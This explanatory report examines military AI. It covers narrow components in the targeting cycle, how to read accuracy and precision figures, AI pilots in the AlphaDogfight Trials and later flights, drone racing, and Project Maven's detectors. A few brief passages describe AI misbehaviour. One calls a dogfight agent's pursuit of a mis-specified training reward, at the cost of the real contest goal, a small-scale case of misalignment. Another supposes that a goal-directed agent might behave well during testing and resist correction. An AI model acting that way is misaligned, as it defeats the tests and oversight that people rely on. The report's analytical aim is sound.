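# Military systems assembled from narrow superhuman components

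## What narrow AI does in an attack, and how to judge it

Military AI today is largely a collection of programs that each do one job. One marks vehicles in drone video, another ranks people as suspects, another matches aircraft to targets, and another steers a drone over the last part of its flight. Armed forces connect these programs to each other and to human staff, which lets them strike far more targets in a day than the staff could handle alone. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets with help from one such platform, the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

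Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task that cannot plan or act outside it. A program that finds trucks in aerial images cannot start looking for something else or order a strike. A general agent is an AI system that can plan and act on its own to pursue goals across many kinds of task. Large language models, which are general-purpose AI models trained mainly on text, fit neither definition well. Staff use them for limited jobs such as querying data and drafting options, but the limits come from the surrounding software, not the model. Some products are already moving towards planning and acting on their own, including one that Tucker (2026) reported on in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. A system labelled narrow may therefore contain parts that are not.

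A superhuman component is a narrow system that beats skilled people at one task, under stated conditions, in accuracy, speed or volume. It can be better than them on one of these measures and worse on another. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Any program that reviews them in a day is superhuman in volume, even if it makes more mistakes per image than the analyst.

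### One truck, six steps

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint manual on targeting, describes an attack as a cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers also call this cycle the kill chain. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which draws on documents that Bloomberg had seen.

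Suppose an army is hunting truck-mounted rocket launchers, and a drone films a truck with a long covered load near a village.

In the find step, a detection program draws a box around a truck and attaches a score, such as 0.87. Analysts can then propose the truck as a potential target, keep watching it, discard it or put it on a no-strike list. Proposing a person, building or object as a target before anyone approves an attack is called target nomination.

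*Fix.* Staff point other sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and its exact location. Data-fusion software can help by lining up the video with radar returns or intercepted radio signals.

*Track.* A tracking program keeps the same label on a truck as it passes behind trees and among other traffic. If the program loses the truck, staff have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. It is worse if the program swaps the labels of two trucks, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

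*Target.* In this step, someone decides whether to attack, and with what. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate civilian harm and compare it with the collateral damage threshold, the number of civilian deaths the commander's rules accept for that kind of target. Software can rank the available weapons and calculate the estimate of civilian harm. Human approval, in which a person accepts or rejects the machine's recommendation to attack, also happens in this step. *JP 3-60* warns that the target step can take a long time because of its many requirements. Some of these are not technical. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether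 it should.

In the *engage* step, the order goes out and the weapon is launched. Checks on the target's identity continue during the attack, since a bus may pull up beside a targeted truck. Terminal guidance, which steers the weapon from on board over the last part of its flight, can take over once an operator has chosen the target.

*Assess.* An image-comparison program can help confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the damage. This does not establish that the target was correctly identified. If a farm truck was mislabeled as a launcher, an assessment that relies on the label will count the truck's destruction as a success.

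According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, AI tools now exist for most of this sequence, from spotting and tracking targets to estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of a strike. The steps can also merge. *JP 3-60* states that when the system that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing are likely to happen almost at once, and the coordination and approval that follow are likely to be much shorter. Most of the time saved comes from the steps where people make checks.

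### Who makes the decision

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Decision support can be used at nearly any stage of the targeting cycle, while autonomous weapons act only when a force carries out the attack.

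The same mistake also leads to harm differently in decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. If a decision-support system marks a farm truck as a launcher, the error does no harm until somebody believes it and acts on it. If an autonomous weapon makes the same error, it attacks the truck unless something stops it. The weapon's user approved a general category of target earlier, but not that particular truck. ICRC (2022), the position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes such weapons as triggering a strike when sensor data fit a generalised "target profile".

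Discussions of human control usually sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, sets out the usual meanings:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles belong here, though nobody steers them after launch.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, while a person watches and can halt it.
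- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action.

These labels are less strict than they sound. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, numbered 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons to include those a supervisor can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon with a person "on the loop" is therefore autonomous under the US definition. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes such judgment from manual control of the weapon. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

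The same hardware can also move between categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Anyone judging a Patriot battery therefore needs to know its settings on the day in question, because the product description doesn't show which mode was in use.

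David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is sensible in principle, but an operator who has no independent view of the truck, and little time to get one, may do nothing more than approve the machine's recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun connect this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A requirement that a human approve every strike therefore doesn't establish how much checking that person does.

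### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A false positive is a person or object wrongly marked as a target. Two measures describe a detector's mistakes. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector marks. Precision is the share of marked people and objects that really are targets. Precision matters more to the farmer in the truck, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets in the whole population searched and has nothing to do with the software.

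The figures below are invented. The first two columns use the same detector, which marks 95% of launchers and wrongly marks 5% of other vehicles.

| | Test set | Real front | Real front, after snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles examined | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real launchers (base rate) | 5,000 (50%) | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Launchers marked | 4,750 | 95 | 70 |
| Other vehicles marked | 250 | 495 | 990 |
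| Accuracy (all verdicts that are right) | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 95% | 16% | 7% |

On the test set, 19 of every 20 marked vehicles are launchers, but at the front only about one in six is, even though accuracy is still 95%. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of non-targets wrongly marked and *b* the base rate, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. Accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never marked anything would score 99% at the front.

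The last column adds distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Snow changes the outlines of vehicles, so recall drops to 70% and the false alarm rate doubles to 10%. Blanchard and Bruun list failure outside design conditions among the known limits of military AI. In war the shift is often deliberate, because the other side has good reason to use nets, decoys and paint.

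A detector with 16% precision is still useful. It has cut 10,000 vehicles to 590, and the fix step exists to sort those out. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If staff keep only the vehicles that both sensors mark, precision rises to about 78%. That gain depends mostly on the mistakes being unrelated. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, and then the second check raises precision much less.

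Somebody also has to choose the score at which the detector marks a vehicle. A higher threshold marks fewer farm trucks by mistake but misses more launchers, which go on firing. The commander has to decide how to balance these errors, because test results can't determine the right balance.

### Operators, speed and scale

Harm from such systems can come from how people use their output. Operators and commanders set the cut-off score and the collateral damage threshold, and they decide whether to investigate a nomination or treat it as conclusive, so the same software can be used carefully or recklessly. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC places the duty to comply with the law on the people using a system, not on the system itself. It also accepts that well-designed decision support, properly used, may help to reduce civilian harm. But not every bad outcome is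 an operator's fault. Blanchard and Bruun note that design choices made long before anyone uses the system can create a risk of distorted judgement.

Speed causes harm when it leaves too little time to check. Armies want a short sensor-to-shooter time, the time between detecting a target and firing at it, because targets such as launchers move. The former head of US Central Command, Michael Kurilla, said his command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours, ABC 17 News reported. That is one target every 86 seconds. With 20 people approving targets around the clock, each target could get about 29 minutes of one person's attention; with two people, under three minutes. Staff may have examined many fixed targets weeks earlier, so the pace of strikes alone does not measure how much checking took place. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned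 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Even a low error rate produces many wrong strikes when a force attacks many targets. A force that attacks 100 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong makes 4 wrong strikes a day. If a new system halves the error rate but raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, wrong strikes rise to 20 a day. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the force would have done otherwise; it may not be if the alternative was shelling the whole district. But a developer can truthfully report that each strike is more reliable while the people being bombed face more wrong strikes. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if the model misidentifies one kind of farm truck, the error can recur wherever that truck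 is common.

All of these harms can occur with software that has no goals. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, requires a different sort of evidence. A truck detector that fails in snow will also fail in a snow test, if somebody runs one. It does not behave well during testing in order to behave differently later, and it does not resist correction. A capable agent with its own goals might do both, so good test results would be less reassuring. Narrow components largely avoid this problem, but the problems of operators' choices, the shortage of time and the multiplication of errors remain.

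### Questions for a judge

Someone who has to assess one of these systems can get a long way with five questions, asked in this order.

1. **What did the developers measure?** A figure for accuracy is not enough. Ask for precision and recall at the cut-off score that operators actually use, and ask which skilled people the system beat if the claim is "superhuman".

2. **On what data?** The base rate, weather, terrain and enemy deception in the test should resemble those in the field. Directive 3000.09 requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and fresh testing after changes to the system's operating state. According to the Congressional Research Service, though, it does not cover systems that are not weapons, which appears to leave out software that only nominates targets.

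3. **Who checks the output?** Find out whether the reviewer has information that the machine did not use, and whether he or she can reject a recommendation without penalty. A rejection rate near zero might mean an excellent machine or an idle reviewer, and only an independent audit of approved targets can separate the two.

4. **In how much time?** Ask for minutes per target on the busiest day, since an average over a quiet month hides the hours when checking is thinnest.

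5. **What happens after a mistake?** Someone should establish what the target really was, beyond whether the weapon hit it. The finding then has to reach the people who maintain the model, the target lists and the rules, and to reach them before the same error selects another truck.

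## AI pilots that beat humans, and what the contests measured

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five rounds to none. This is probably the best-known claim of superhuman performance in a military task, and it is a good one to examine because a rival team published the design of its agent and AI has since flown real fighters.

An AI pilot's win over humans is evidence of its ability under the conditions of that contest. How far the result generalizes depends on who the human opponents were, how many rounds they fought, what information each side had, and how the contest was scored, especially if the scoring ignored something that would have had serious consequences for a real pilot. The next step is to test whether the AI still wins when one of these conditions changes.

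### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the contest to build trust in AI for close air combat. Eight teams spent about a year building agents to fly a simulated F-16. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, the teams included Lockheed Martin, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and Heron Systems, a Maryland contractor. Each fight was a one-on-one dogfight within visual range, and guns were the only weapon.

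The agents fought each other for three days. Then Heron's winning agent fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, who flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the pilot had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, but lost all five rounds without firing a shot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the tournament and also won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 weapons course.

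A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each round would still lose five in a row about one time in 20, so the score alone doesn't rule out a fairly even match. Better evidence that the match was uneven is that the pilot never got a shot off and that the second agent also won every round, but this is still a tiny sample of pilots. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that others could try, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*. Justin Mock, DARPA's commentator at the event, credited the winner with "superhuman aiming ability" but limited that judgment to "this limited area, in this specific scenario".

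### How the Lockheed Martin agent worked

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The dogfight simulator gave a reward only when the agent had its gun on the opponent at close range. An untrained agent moving the controls at random almost never earns that reward, so it has little to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for behaviour that helps the agent win, such as getting behind the opponent or staying clear of the ground.

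These rewards depend mainly on two angles. The track angle measures how far the opponent lies off the agent's nose, so zero means the agent is pointing straight at the opponent. The adverse angle measures how far the agent lies off the opponent's tail, so zero means the agent is directly behind the opponent.

The team trained three neural networks, or policies, each able to fly a whole fight in its own style:

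- The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay where the opponent can do nothing about it. The main positional part of its reward is close to +1 when it sits behind the opponent and points at it, and close to −1 when the roles are reversed. A nose-to-nose meeting also scores about −1, so this policy learned to avoid one.
- The aggressive shooter gets its reward for pointing the gun at the opponent from any direction, head-on included. Its reward for a shot is about twice as large at just over 1,000 feet as at the far end of the gun's range.
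- The conservative shooter gets the same reward for near and far shots over most of that range. It settles for weaker shots if they let it keep a good position.

All three policies receive the same data about both aircraft, and the active one sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A fourth network, the policy selector, chooses which policy is active ten times per simulated second, so each choice lasts five control steps. The team froze the three policies before training the selector. The selector's reward was closer to the contest's scoring, with a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent and another for flying too low.

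Training a low-level policy took up to a month, and training the selector took up to a week. The agent first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' agents, and the training program matched it more often against opponents that had beaten it. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays, and the team altered the reward functions until the flying looked right, so a good deal of the agent's skill came from people who knew how to dogfight.

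The selector did at least as well against every opponent as the best single policy. The version that Lockheed Martin entered beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, but it lost 15 to 26 of every 100 rounds against three test opponents that the team had built. It was still some way from mastering even this simplified fight.

### What the scoring rewarded

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its opponent's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

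*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

and zero at any other distance. At 2,500 feet that gives 500/2500, or 0.2 per second. At 1,000 feet it gives 2000/2500, or 0.8. One second of good aim at the shorter distance was therefore worth four at the longer one. The cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, which favours a pilot that can correct its aim 50 times a second. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet of altitude, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

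Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent in every fight, kept its gun aimed at it, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on, the Center for Public Integrity explained, partly to prevent accidents and partly because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris. The agents had no training in such safety rules, The Washington Times (2024) noted.

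This was arguably a good tactic rather than a loophole, since the 500-foot limit is a training rule and an air force might accept more risk with an uncrewed aircraft. But Heron's agent lost 16 fights against other agents while winning 213, or about 7% of the fights that produced a winner. Every round of the contest began with a new aircraft, whereas a single aircraft with a 7% chance of being shot down in each fight would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten.

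Lockheed Martin's agent is a clearer case of a reward that didn't match what the designers wanted. In the final against Heron it scored 7% more shots, but from further away, so they did less damage. It often lost when Heron's agent had little health left. It also seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept attacking.

Pope and colleagues suspect a training shortcut. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to make fights last longer and give the agent more shooting practice. This may have taught it to pass up immediate damage in favor of a good position later. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so it could not tell when one more second of shooting would win the fight.

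Their published formulas also suggest a more direct cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. The table compares the contest's damage with the selector's training reward, calculated from those formulas.

| Distance (feet) | Contest damage per second | Reward for aiming at the opponent (share of maximum) | Penalty for being in its sights (share of maximum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
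| 1,500 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |
| 800 | 0.88 | 2% | 100% |
| 600 | 0.96 | 0% | 100% |

Within 1,000 feet of its opponent, the damage an aircraft could inflict kept rising as it closed in, but the training reward for inflicting it almost disappeared, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights remained. Breaking off at 800 feet therefore made sense under the training reward, even though it was a mistake under the contest's rules. At a steady closing speed, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet makes up 12% of the firing run but accounts for 23% of the possible damage.

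This resembles misalignment on a small scale. The agent pursued something its makers hadn't intended, though it could do so only by flying, and they could see the result by watching the fights. The same error in a real aircraft could lead to its loss.

### What the simulator left out

The biggest omission was sensor noise. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of its opponent, even when the opponent was behind it. The human pilot had to look for the opponent, with some help from an icon that pointed towards it when it was out of view and a red flash when it was scoring hits. A real fighter has to locate the enemy with radar, infrared and other sensors, all of which can be wrong or lose the target. Some of the "superhuman aiming" therefore came from having perfect information about where to aim.

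The trials also excluded missiles, which matter more than guns in modern air combat. The only other aircraft in each round was an enemy F-16. The organisers had therefore completed the finding, fixing and identifying steps of the targeting cycle before the agent took over, so the trials offer no evidence about whether an AI pilot would attack the right aircraft.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when they ran it on a different type of graphics processor. They suspect that the processors round numbers differently. At 50 control steps a second, those differences built up until the aircraft was in a different place, which sometimes changed who won the fight. To fix this, the team trained the agent with inputs cut to six decimal places and control outputs cut to two.

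Test results therefore apply only to the combination of software and hardware that was tested, and a buyer needs new tests if the supplier changes the processor. Differences this small could also decide some rounds, which is another reason to distrust results from only a handful of them.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

DARPA and the US Air Force moved AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft in flight. An agent first controlled its flight path in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the 2023 flights as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range. The Washington Times reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say who won.

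The programme made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to switch the AI off during a dogfight.

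The lack of interventions is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, having no interventions would be consistent with up to about a 13% chance of needing one on any given flight. The team was also retraining agents daily and reprogramming the aircraft overnight, so the flights didn't test one fixed system. They showed that engineers could put a learning-based agent in charge of a fighter, under close supervision, without an accident. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, similarly said that treating dogfighting as the goal "misses the point", because the team picked it as a way to start testing AI in the air.

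In April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, said that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. This is real progress on the simulator's biggest omission, because the agent used data from a sensor instead of perfect information. But the success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts, and intercepting one T-38 is easier than fighting a pilot who is trying to win.

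In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. On the third flight the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. Targeting data came from the Gripen E's own sensors and a radar aircraft, and in some runs the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the source for these details, gives no score.

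Helsing's vice president for AI estimated that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of simulation. That is a superhuman amount of experience, but its value depends on how accurate the simulator is. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent, and expected the remaining human advantage to disappear quickly. His opinion is worth considering because he has flown the aircraft, but he also works for the company that sells it.

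The United States is now converting ordinary F-16s for AI control as well. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one fitted with a kit from VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force. The pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, and the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, or AIR, will use these aircraft to develop agents for fights beyond visual range between several aircraft on each side. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says AI-enabled systems regularly fly mock dogfights within visual range.

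### Drone racing, where somebody published the score

Unlike the fighter tests, races with small drones have pitted AI against people in a series of physical contests with public results. The human pilots steer their drones through a course of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reported that the Swift system won several races against each of three human champions. Swift flew with onboard sensors, but its developers had used motion capture, in which external cameras precisely measure a drone's position, to help train the part that corrected its position estimates. The races took place on a controlled indoor track.

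A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed most of that help. The organisers built the drones and the track, banned external aids, and allowed each AI drone one forward-looking camera plus motion sensors. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system, from Delft University of Technology, in *MonoRace*. One neural network picked out the gates in the camera image, and software combined this with a model of the drone's motion to estimate the drone's position. A second, very small network set the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first AI win over a human pilot in an international drone race.

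The individual heats were less clear-cut than the headline result. None of the three champions finished the heat against the Delft drone, and in the final the Delft drone didn't finish either. Two other AI teams' drones failed to finish and lost to humans. There is little doubt that the Delft drone was faster. Its best time was about 16.6 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. Its weakness was reliability, and the faster of the several versions the team had trained were less robust. The most reliable version completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds.

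Bahnam and colleagues also found that their simulator predicted finishing times closely but crashes less well, because it didn't accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Claims based on simulated dogfights call for similar caution, since a simulator can accurately predict how well an agent performs when things go well but misjudge how often they go badly.

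The human champion, Minchan Kim, won a rematch in January 2026, beating an AI drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. The news agency Bernama reported that the institute's drone had set the fastest AI lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. It lost the deciding heat when it clipped a gate and couldn't recover. In Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could make theirs lose control. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one finished.

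The best AI racers are superhuman at flying a known course fast, but not yet at recovering from trouble. War is harder in both respects. A racing gate has a known size and stays in place, whereas an attack drone's terminal guidance must follow a target that may move, hide or look like something else.

### Uncrewed fighters with real missiles

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 it announced that one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired a missile from an internal weapons bay in November. Turkey and Australia have carried out similar firings, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

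These tests and the flights leading up to them matter for safety, but unlike AlphaDogfight, they did not measure whether an aircraft's software could outfight a pilot. Both American aircraft fired real missiles at digital targets, which exist only as data. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that humans kept oversight of the YFQ-44A's weapon release. The YFQ-42A fired in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the YFQ-42A's handling, its data link to the missile and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely.

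Rogoway reports that the Air Force has already ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 by 2032. The published tests give it reason to think that AI can fly a fighter under supervision, use a live sensor to reach a firing position, and beat a very good pilot in a simulated gunfight with perfect information. They don't include a scored fight between real aircraft with missiles, jamming and several aircraft on each side, which is the kind of fighting these aircraft are for. In July 2026 James Valpiani, the general then running AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in such fights and how far anyone could trust it.

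## Finding objects in imagery

The simulator in the AlphaDogfight Trials gave each agent its opponent's exact position. In a real attack, somebody usually has to find the target first, in drone video or satellite images. The US military now uses detectors, programs that pick out objects in images, to make the first pass over much of this material. A fair amount of public evidence exists about how well they work, but most of it comes from journalists rather than published test reports.

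### How a detector marks a truck

To build a detector, people first go through thousands of images, draw a rectangle around each tank or truck, and record what it is. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced most of the public evidence, needed more than 150,000 hand-labelled images for its first training sets, according to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

During training, a neural network predicts boxes and labels for these images. The training software measures how far the predictions are from the boxes and labels people made, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can mark objects in new images. For each object, it outputs the corners of a box, a label such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. People set a threshold, and the analyst doesn't see boxes that score below it.

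A detector's score often can't be read as a probability. If the detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the boxes with scores near 0.9 are correct. Developers can check this on test images, but the result holds only for similar images. Many networks also divide the score among only the categories in their training data, so an unfamiliar object can get a high score in the wrong category.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but Simpson said its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

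*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) recommends that systems flag low-confidence results to users. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped much here, because such a warning works only if the confidence score falls when accuracy does.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose an army searches a strip of front 100 km long and 10 km deep for 40 rocket launchers. Software cuts the satellite image into 100,000 squares, each 100 metres wide, and a detector scores every square. The figures below are invented and assume that an analyst needs 30 seconds to check each square the detector marks.

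| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision | Time to check all marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 47% | 19 minutes |
| 0.7 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 13% | 1.9 hours |
| 0.5 | 36 | 4 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 8.6 hours |
| 0.3 | 38 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.8% | 42 hours |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly marks just 1% of the squares without launchers, which gives about 1,000 false alarms. Because launchers are so rare here, only one marked square in 29 contains a launcher.

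Each extra launcher found also brings more false alarms as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 15 false alarms per extra launcher, from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 133, and from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 2,000.

The right threshold depends on what happens to a false alarm, and one that suits a search can be far too low for a weapon. If an analyst dismisses each false alarm in 30 seconds, 133 of them take a little over an hour, which is a small effort to find a rocket launcher. If a weapon attacks every marked square, even the strictest setting in the table is far too loose, because more than half the strikes would hit something else.

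Whether a detector is acceptable also depends on where it is used. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, describes one line of thinking among US planners. In a war at sea, they might give civilian ships time to leave an area, then treat whatever remains as hostile. They would accept detectors there that they wouldn't accept in a city. This makes some sense, because an area without civilian ships has a much higher base rate of real targets, but it relies on the civilians having received the warning and left.

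The number of false alarms in the table is plausible. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a single pass over the imaginary front would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take about 83 hours to check. A higher threshold would presumably have produced fewer false alarms but missed more vehicles.

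### Project Maven and Google

The Pentagon wanted detectors because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Allen wrote that in 2017 a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the data from one drone, and that most of the imagery disappeared without anyone looking at it. Much of their work also consisted of tedious tasks, such as counting cars and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

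In April 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven, a team of six, to apply AI to drone video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led it. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with a lot of data, where occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous. Shanahan described the job as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data", according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022). Three-person teams of analysts had been doing this by hand. With software searching the video first, the analysts could in theory spend more time confirming what it found.

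Google was one of the companies that supplied the AI. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the work and several engineers resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

The protest affected the company more than the software. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Palantir, a data company, later built the Maven Smart System, the platform where staff now view the detections. Google dropped its pledge on weapons less than seven years after making it.

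Part of the dispute was whether a program that only finds objects contributes to killing. Pentagon officials presented Maven as an intelligence tool, but *Point, click, destroy* says its founders meant it to speed up the kill chain from the start. Allen had pointed out in 2017 that the stakes are fairly low when software counts cars, but that drone footage can also help determine whether a person is a lawful target. The detector may be the same in both cases, and its narrowness doesn't limit what people do with its output.

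### Reported accuracy

Early reports of Maven's performance conflict. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in 2017. Kraus writes that in the first deployment, in Somalia, special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

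These figures may come from different versions of the software or from different places. Both could also be true of the same detector, since one measures accuracy and the other implies a precision below 50%. The software's errors included labelling clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, identifying trees as people and rocks as buildings.

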